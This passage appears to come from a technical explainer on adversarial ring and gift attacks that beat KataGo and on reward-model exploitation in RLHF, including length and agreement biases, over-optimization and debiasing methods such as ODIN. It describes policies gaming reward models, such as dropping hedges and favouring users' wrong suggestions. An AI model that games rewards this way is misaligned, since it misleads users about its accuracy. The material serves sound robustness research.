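None of these studies compares attacks on matched networks with and without the ownership and score heads, and KataGo and Leela Zero differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of the heads. A fair test would require training a separate attacker against each of two equally strong networks that differ only in their training targets.

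### Counting the same liberties twice

Wu proposes that the networks count liberties with a method that works for almost every group but fails on large rings. In a convolutional network, each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, the network could pass partial counts from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties to the counts that reach it.

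Suppose 20 stones in a line have four liberties, each touching only one stone. After 19 steps, complete counts from both directions have reached every stone. Adding these to a stone's own liberties gives the correct total, four. If the same stones form a ring, the counts keep going around. After 40 steps, the count from each direction has gone around twice and reached eight. Each stone's total is then at least 16, so a group that the opponent is about to capture looks very safe.

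The correct method counts each empty point next to the group once, which requires the network to track the points it has already counted. Wu argues that omitting this tracking simplifies the calculation and rarely matters in practice. He estimates that large rings that are not already safe for another reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. A faulty count would then work in more than 99.9% of games, so training would do little to correct it. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, are common and fit within a few layers, so the network can learn them separately.

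Wu's main evidence comes from editing positions. When he breaks the ring but keeps the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement consistently disappears. Whether most of the liberties are inside or outside the ring makes no difference. One participant in the discussion doubted that counting liberties could fully explain the misjudgement, because KataGo solves simpler problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his view, since the failures occur specifically when a large ring is present.

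He is more than 70% confident that this explanation is broadly right. He also recommends examining how networks count eyes, the separate enclosed spaces that keep a group alive, because he sees the same misjudgement there. Overcounting eyes would have a more consistent effect than overcounting liberties, because a group with many liberties can still die, but a group with two or more eyes is almost always alive. A network that counts one eye twice would therefore treat the group as permanently safe.

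KataGo also loses large groups that are not rings. Earlier in its training, Wang and colleagues' attacker won mostly by capturing such groups. KataGo sometimes filled one of a group's last two liberties to keep its stones connected, which let the attacker capture them all. This attack worked against the network without search but almost never at 4,096 visits. Faulty liberty counting therefore seems to be a broader problem, which search has the most trouble correcting in rings.

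### Differences at layer 26

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside KataGo's network. They constructed pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, with a complete ring in only one of them. The difference barely affected the score and did not change which groups were alive, how many liberties they had or which move was best. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions very differently.

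At layer 25 of the 40-block network, the activations for the two positions were fairly similar. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board. A channel holds one number for each point, so an error in one of these channels could affect the evaluation everywhere.

The same channels stood out in a position built by hand and in one from a real game. They also stood out, though less strongly, in a position adapted from a game, where the ring was safe. As a control, Wang and colleagues moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and the channels showed no unusual difference.

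They then compared the network with a later version that had trained on ring positions. On a position with a ring, the two networks differed in the same layer 26 channels that breaking the ring had changed in the original network. Training on rings had changed the activations in much the same way.

This suggests that the error is in the trunk, not in the value head's weights. The error probably begins before layer 26, because the original and retrained networks already differed noticeably by layers 21 and 22. The comparison covers only a few positions. Wang and colleagues did not test whether replacing the activations in the suspicious channels would correct KataGo's evaluation, so they have not shown that these channels cause the error.

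### Why ownership labels miss the error

KataGo's error fits the case where the trunk uses a faulty rule to compute a reliable feature, here the safety of a group. The value function would be worse in ordinary games if it relied less on group safety. The rule has to change, which requires examples where it gives the wrong answer.

Losing a ring would strongly correct the network's ownership prediction at each of the ring's points. But self-play contains few large rings, so the network rarely receives this correction.

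Even the rings that do occur can reinforce the network's error. If both copies of KataGo evaluate a vulnerable ring as safe, the opposing copy may not try to capture it. The ring then survives to the end of the game, and the ownership labels match the mistaken evaluation.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested ownership predictions directly. They trained a ten-block convolutional network with an ownership head on a million human games. In an example from one of KataGo's losses, this head assigned the ring to the player who was about to lose it. Across 24 games with rings, its mean squared error was 2.58 on a scale where 1 means Black owns the point and −1 means White does. The predictions were therefore less accurate than a constant output of 0, which would have an error of 1.

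These results come from human games, so training without self-play can also lead to the error. This fits Wu's view that rarity is an important cause, since large vulnerable rings are rare in human games too.

### Adding rings to the training games

In December 2022, Wu began adding the missing examples to KataGo's training. He selected positions from the attacker's games and spent several hours creating variations, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. About 0.08% of self-play games then started from these positions. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other kinds of ring.

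Wu reported that the predictions for many ring positions changed dramatically within about two months. By May 2023, the original attacker's win rate against KataGo's network without search had fallen from 100% to 5.9%. The training games still produced the same kinds of labels, so the improvement came from new positions, not a new target. Ownership labels may have helped the network learn from these positions faster, but the effect is unknown because there is no comparison network that lacked them.

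New attackers soon beat the retrained networks. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further against the May 2023 network, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before ring training | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
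| December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |

In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo gives up two stones where it would normally recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. As a result, one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's inputs mark moves that this rule currently forbids, yet the network misjudges the sequence that leads to the forbidden recapture.

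In February 2024, Wu added positions from two of these attacks to the training games. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero, and the earlier ring attack's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then found the new ring attack, which is shown in the last two rows of the table. They started from an existing attacker and used 293 days of computation on one V100 graphics processor, compared with about 41,500 days to train the KataGo network.

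Tseng and colleagues also alternated between training KataGo and training the attacker for nine rounds. In the KataGo phases, 18% of the games were against the latest attacker and the rest were self-play. With a moderate amount of search, each new KataGo network usually beat the attacker it had trained against. But the last attacker won 42% of its games against the last network, even at 65,536 visits.

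The attacks from different rounds varied mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. A human can defend against all of these attacks in the same way. The networks seem to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning a general method. Wu likewise observed that ring positions involve many distinct tactical cases, and that the network learns some of them more slowly than others.

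The defence did increase the computation needed for an attack. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took about 18 times as much computation as training KataGo. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a much larger and more varied set of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, so their results do not show how KataGo's 2026 networks would perform.

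### A transformer with KataGo's heads

All the Go programs known to misjudge rings had convolutional networks, so Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's trunk with a vision transformer, which can pass information between any two parts of the board in a single layer. They trained the new network from scratch on games it played against itself. The program reached roughly the level of the best human players and won two of three games against professionals.

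The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After retraining, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also constructed a ring on an 11×11 board that the transformer misjudged, so the error is not limited to rings too large for the network to process. Their companion web page, *Vision transformer*, describes a game in which Pelrine beat the program with his own ring attack.

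The transformer had a different trunk from KataGo but the same output layers, including those for ownership and score. This combination did not prevent the error. Because both networks had the extra targets, the experiment doesn't test whether those targets help or hurt.

It also weakens the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolution, because a transformer does not have to pass counts from neighbour to neighbour. Wu had said he did not know whether a transformer would do better. A transformer could still learn a faulty shortcut for judging groups if rings were rare in its training games. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause instead, but Ju and colleagues' convolutional network made the same kind of error after learning from human games.

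The design of the trunk may still affect how serious the error is. Ju and colleagues replaced three of the ten blocks in their convolutional network with transformer blocks. The error in ownership predictions for ring positions fell from 2.58 to 1.07 in the mixed network, which is no better than always predicting 0. The original attacker beat the convolutional network in 70.4% of games that started from positions already containing a ring, and beat the mixed network in 23.9%. They did not retrain the attacker against the mixed network, so that network may be more vulnerable than this result suggests.

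Tseng and colleagues also tracked how vulnerable their programs were during training. The transformer became vulnerable to the original attack early on and showed no sign of becoming less so. Vulnerability increased with playing strength in both the transformer and a smaller convolutional network trained for comparison. A target that helps a program become strong sooner could therefore also make it vulnerable sooner, but Tseng and colleagues did not test this by varying the targets.

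One of the transformer's games against a professional shows another effect of missing training examples. The transformer fell behind in a complicated opening called the flying dagger, which earlier Go programs had also handled badly. KataGo had trained on positions made specifically to correct this weakness, but the transformer had not. The professional agreed to avoid the opening in a rematch, and the transformer won.

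### Ladders and liberty counts as inputs

KataGo's Go-specific inputs address two other weaknesses of Go programs. Wang and colleagues report that the ladder input fixed the trouble with ladders, where the outcome can depend on a stone on the far side of the board. With liberty counts as inputs, the network missed fewer immediate captures.

An input of this kind gives the right answer even for a position unlike any in the training games, which an auxiliary target can't guarantee. But someone has to know about the weakness and have an algorithm that solves it. Nobody can calculate the final owner of every point in advance, so true ownership can't be used as an input.

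Ju and colleagues measured how much their networks learned about ladders without such help. They froze each trained trunk and trained a new head on it to predict whether the threatened stones would escape. The head was right for 59.2% of ladders with the convolutional trunk and 80.0% with the mixed one. They used equal numbers of successful and failed escapes and counted any uncertain answer as wrong.

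KataGo already had liberty counts as inputs when it lost to the ring attack, so those counts were not enough to prevent the loss. Wu thinks Go networks mainly estimate how many moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group. This can differ from the number of liberties, because the opponent may need preparatory moves before filling some of them. If the trunk makes this estimate by passing information around the group, it can go wrong on a ring even when the liberty counts are correct.

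### A territory feature without ownership labels

A network can also learn something close to ownership without ownership labels. In 2017, before KataGo, Wu trained a smaller network only to predict the next move in human games. When he visualized its activations, he found a feature that a Go player would recognize as predicted territory.

Predicting good moves evidently requires a rough estimate of which areas each player will control. Wu thinks this partly explains why AlphaGo Zero improved so much when its policy and value heads shared a trunk, since training on moves can already produce a feature that the value head needs. Leela Zero may have a similar feature for the same reason, even though it has no ownership head.

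If so, ownership targets might help a network learn this feature sooner or more accurately without adding anything entirely new. Wu's visualization can't show how large that benefit is, because he didn't compare the network with one trained on ownership labels. It also doesn't show whether the feature was correct for rare shapes such as large rings.

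## Reward models for language models: extra heads against length and style

The programs that beat KataGo trained against a fixed copy of it until they found positions it misjudged. Training a chatbot by reinforcement learning from human feedback puts another kind of value function under similar pressure. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a network called a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers. The chatbot, which is the policy here, then learns to write answers that score highly. It can raise its score by writing better answers or by finding ones that the reward model overrates, even though nobody intends an attack.

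A reward model is a value function for an agent that makes one move, writing an answer, and then receives its reward. Its trunk is a pretrained language model, and a small head turns the trunk's features into a score r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. The usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

ranking loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here y_w is the answer the rater chose, y_l is the other one, and σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. Each comparison gives one label for two answers that may differ in many ways. The label doesn't show which difference mattered, just as the result of a Go game doesn't show which moves mattered.

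### Length, formatting and agreement

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) examined 14 widely used sets of comparisons and found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. *BA-DPO* (2026) found that raters in one dataset chose the longer answer 73% of the time when it was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Formatting gave an answer nearly the same advantage.

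Length correlates weakly with quality, since a thorough answer is usually longer than a vague one. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether people's true preferences are independent of length. A method that removes all influence of length may therefore discard some information about quality.

Agreement with the user is another weak correlate. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions that each model could answer correctly on its own. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

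### Over-optimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) calls it over-optimization when a policy trains too hard against an imperfect reward model, so that the measured reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Measuring true quality would take a huge number of human ratings, so the experiments used a "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels comparisons between answers, a second reward model (the proxy) learns from those labels, and the policy trains against the proxy. Both models can then score the policy's answers.

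The gold reward depends on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the fitted curve for policies trained by reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much the policy's distribution over answers has changed. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training set. The curve peaks at log d = α/β − 1, so when β is small relative to α, the policy can move further before quality drops.

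The same problem can occur without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the answer with the highest reward model score is selected. The KL divergence is at most about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5 for n = 405.

### ODIN's length head

ODIN, a reward model from researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, has an auxiliary head that tracks something the reward should not depend on, unlike KataGo's ownership head, which predicts something the value should depend on. The researchers discard ODIN's auxiliary head before training the policy.

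In the design that *ODIN* (2024) describes, two linear heads share a trunk. One produces a quality score q and the other a length score ℓ. The ranking loss applies to their sum, so together they have to explain the raters' choices. Two more terms separate them:

length loss = |ρ(q, L)| − ρ(ℓ, L)

orthogonality loss = |W_q · W_ℓ|

L is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer, and ρ is the correlation across a batch of training examples. The length loss pushes q's correlation with L towards 0 and ℓ's towards 1. The orthogonality loss pushes the heads' weight vectors, W_q and W_ℓ, towards a right angle, so that the heads use different directions in the trunk's features. The researchers gave both losses a coefficient of 1. They also normalized the weight vectors, because a quality head with all its weights at zero would otherwise satisfy both losses.

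Suppose answer A has 300 tokens and answer B has 100, and the heads give these scores:

| | Quality head | Length head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 300 tokens | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| B, 100 tokens | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

A's summed score is 0.3 higher than B's, which predicts a 57% chance that a rater will choose A. Without the length head, B's score is 0.6 higher, so the policy learns to write answers more like B.

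The length head also affects what the quality head learns. If the rater chose A, the ranking loss pushes A's score up relative to B's with a strength of 1 minus the predicted probability, or 0.43. A quality head alone would have predicted 35% for A, and the push would have been 0.65. Because the length head already accounts for part of the rater's choice, training raises the quality head's score for A by less.

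The researchers trained ODIN and an ordinary reward model on about 22,000 human comparisons, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter language model. The table shows how often each agreed with the raters on test pairs.

| Reward model | Chosen answer longer | Chosen answer shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Two heads, length loss only | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| Two heads, both extra losses | 82.4% | 45.4% |

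Overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, and the correlation between the quality score and length was −0.03. However, ODIN's quality head still favored longer answers more often than raters did. Raters chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, while the accuracies in the table imply about 73% for the quality head and 78% for the ordinary model. Some of that preference may be justified, since longer answers are sometimes better. But the length loss measures correlation across answers to many different prompts, whereas a rater compares two answers to the same prompt. If prompts that call for long answers tend to get low scores, the overall correlation can be zero even though the longer answer in each pair has an advantage.

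Policies trained with ODIN improved. GPT-4 judged their answers against those of the starting model, and because GPT-4 also tends to favour long answers, the researchers compared methods at equal average length. Above 210 tokens, ODIN's best policies always did better than the best policies trained with the ordinary reward model, even though the researchers had tried more settings for the ordinary model, including length penalties. Eight students compared answers at three lengths, and at each length they preferred ODIN's policy to one trained with a length penalty.

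### A text-generation loss on the trunk

A reward model can also fail because training damages its trunk. The reward head starts with random weights, so its early corrections can distort features that the language model had learned from far more text than any set of comparisons contains. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, try to prevent this by keeping the original head that predicts text and training it alongside the reward head:

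loss = (1 − α) · ranking loss + α · text loss

text loss = −log σ( β log π(y_w | x) )

Here π(y_w | x) is the probability that the text head gives to the chosen answer, and β is 0.1. This probability is a product over the answer's tokens, so the trunk gets feedback on each token as well as on the rater's choice. The default α is only 0.01.

The comparison used a 2-billion-parameter language model and training sets of three sizes. "Familiar data" in the table means held-out comparisons from the training dataset. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench are separate datasets with different prompts and answers. The "frozen trunk" rows are for models in which only the reward head was trained.

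| Comparisons | Reward model | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Ordinary | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| | Frozen trunk | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| | With text loss | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| | Frozen trunk | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| | With text loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
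| | Frozen trunk | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| | With text loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

With 8,000 comparisons, training the whole network gave a lower score on HHH-Alignment than freezing the trunk, which supports the idea that training distorts useful features. Adding the text loss improved results in every column. With 400,000 comparisons, it added 1.1 points on familiar data and 6.4 on HHH-Alignment, so it mainly improved robustness.

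Yang and colleagues also tested for over-optimization with a gold reward model. In best-of-n sampling with 7-billion-parameter reward models, the text loss raised the gold reward to 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary model. When they trained policies with PPO and no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the other methods' gold rewards soon began to fall while their proxy rewards kept rising. With the text loss, both rose. The advantage remained after they reversed a random 25% of the training labels.

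The text loss does not target any particular cue, and these tests don't show which unreliable features the model stopped using. Yang and colleagues found that a text-loss weight of α = 0.1 was already too large for good results on unfamiliar data. When another team later reran the method, it scored below an ordinary reward model at every weight from 0.01 to 10, so the benefit may also depend on details of the training setup.

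### Preference and attribute heads together

That rerun comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. Their own design is the closest to KataGo's. One head learns from comparisons, and another predicts separate scores for attributes of an answer, such as helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity:

loss = −log σ( w·f(y_w) − w·f(y_l) ) + ‖W f(y) − a‖²

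The trunk's features are f, the preference head's weights are w, and the attribute head's weights are W. The vector a holds the attribute scores for answer y, and these scored answers can come from a different dataset than the comparisons. If the policy trains against the preference head alone, the attribute scores affect it only through the trunk.

With 40,000 comparisons and 20,000 answers scored by people, the preference head's average on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 64.2 to 71.0. Part of this gain could come from the additional answers. A smaller experiment avoids that problem by turning the attribute scores into comparisons, so both heads learn from the same dataset. The RewardBench score still rose, from 52.9 to 56.4. In this experiment, the overall preference is calculated from the attributes, much as ownership of the points determines the score in Go, so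 the result supports Wu's rule about predicting the parts of an outcome.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the reward models still worked when the policy's prompts came from a different dataset than the comparisons. With a 2-billion-parameter model, ODIN's gold reward rose modestly in best-of-n sampling but fell during PPO training. With the text loss, gold reward rose during PPO but fell in best-of-n sampling. The joint design improved gold reward in both tests, even when only the preference head supplied the reward. For this experiment, the team used attribute scores only for answers that also appeared in the comparisons, so the gain did not come from additional text.

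Sharing the trunk was important. When the team trained separate preference and attribute models and averaged their scores, the combination did worse in best-of-n sampling than the preference model alone, because the attribute model was weak.

The joint design's lead over the text loss is less certain than its lead over an ordinary reward model. With 40,000 comparisons, Zhang and colleagues report 77.4% on HHH-Alignment for the joint design and 75.1% for the text loss. But Yang and colleagues had reported 78.7% for the text loss with the same base model and number of comparisons.

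Zhang and colleagues also prove that a high preference score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. The guarantee applies to the attribute scores the network predicts, so it is little help against an answer that both heads score too highly. In one of their experiments, policies trained against an ordinary reward model improved only in complexity and verbosity, while those trained against the joint model improved in all five attributes. This result has a similar limitation, because the joint model's own attribute head did the scoring.

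### One bias in place of another

Removing one unreliable feature can make a policy exploit a different one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a strong reward model while subtracting a penalty for each token. They did four runs at each of three penalty levels, including zero. The table compares no penalty with the largest penalty.

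| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their levels from before training, so the penalty caused the harm. Phrases that express doubt take up tokens, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so dropping those phrases both reduces the penalty and raises the reward model's score. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Two of the four benchmarks on which ODIN's policies maintained their performance were multiple-choice, so those results would not rule out a similar problem.

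Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The same corrected reward model can lead to any of these outcomes, depending on which language model is trained against it. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different language models, or to select among their answers, and then measuring length, confidence and agreement as well as quality. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias cleanly.

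Some reward models have already overcorrected for length bias. Fein and colleagues took school mathematics problems and paired an incorrect solution with either a short correct one or a wordy correct one. An older reward model favoured the wordy solutions. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to reduce length bias, more often preferred the incorrect solution when the correct one was wordy. *RATE* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about a reward model designed to correct several biases. The model's improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and it may have started penalizing complexity.

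Some biases are also harder to separate from quality than others. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's features that distinguishes wordy correct solutions from short ones, and removing it reduced length bias with little loss of accuracy. The same procedure could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without causing other harm, such as less agreement with correct ones. ODIN's linear heads would probably face the same difficulty, since they can separate only what the trunk represents in different directions.

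Newer designs are meant to separate several cues at once. *BiasReducer* (2026) trains chosen dimensions of a compressed representation to track length, agreement and confidence, using rewritten answers to identify each one. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the features into those that should determine the reward and those that should not. Its rewards for mathematical answers barely changed with length (standard deviation 0.03 across length groups). That test used existing answers, so by Lamparth and colleagues' argument it can't show what a policy would do when trained against the reward model.

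### Human judgement and the rules of Go

These studies test robustness more directly than the Go studies do. Yang et al. and Zhang et al. trained reward models with and without an extra target, then compared them on unfamiliar data and against policies that exploit the models' errors. No such comparison exists for KataGo's ownership target.

The labels are less trustworthy than in Go, however, because an attribute score is a rater's opinion, while the rules of Go determine who owns each point of a finished board. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) found signs of a halo effect, where raters who judge several criteria at once let their view of one influence their scores on the others. A rater impressed by a long, neatly formatted answer may also give it a high score for correctness. The correctness head would then train the trunk to represent the same unreliable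 features that influenced the comparisons, and collecting more such scores would not help.

Using a language model as the rater makes labels cheaper but adds that model's biases. Zhang and colleagues compared attribute models trained on 240,000 answers scored by GPT models with others trained on 20,000 answers scored by people. On RewardBench, training on the human scores gave better results with a 2-billion-parameter network (55.8 against 50.6), but training on the GPT scores gave better results with a 7-billion-parameter network (76.3 against 66.0).

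The gold reward in both teams' experiments is also an estimate of quality, produced by a 7-billion-parameter network trained on a large collection of comparisons. If that network favours long answers, a policy can raise its gold reward by writing longer ones, and this will show up in the test as an improvement in quality.
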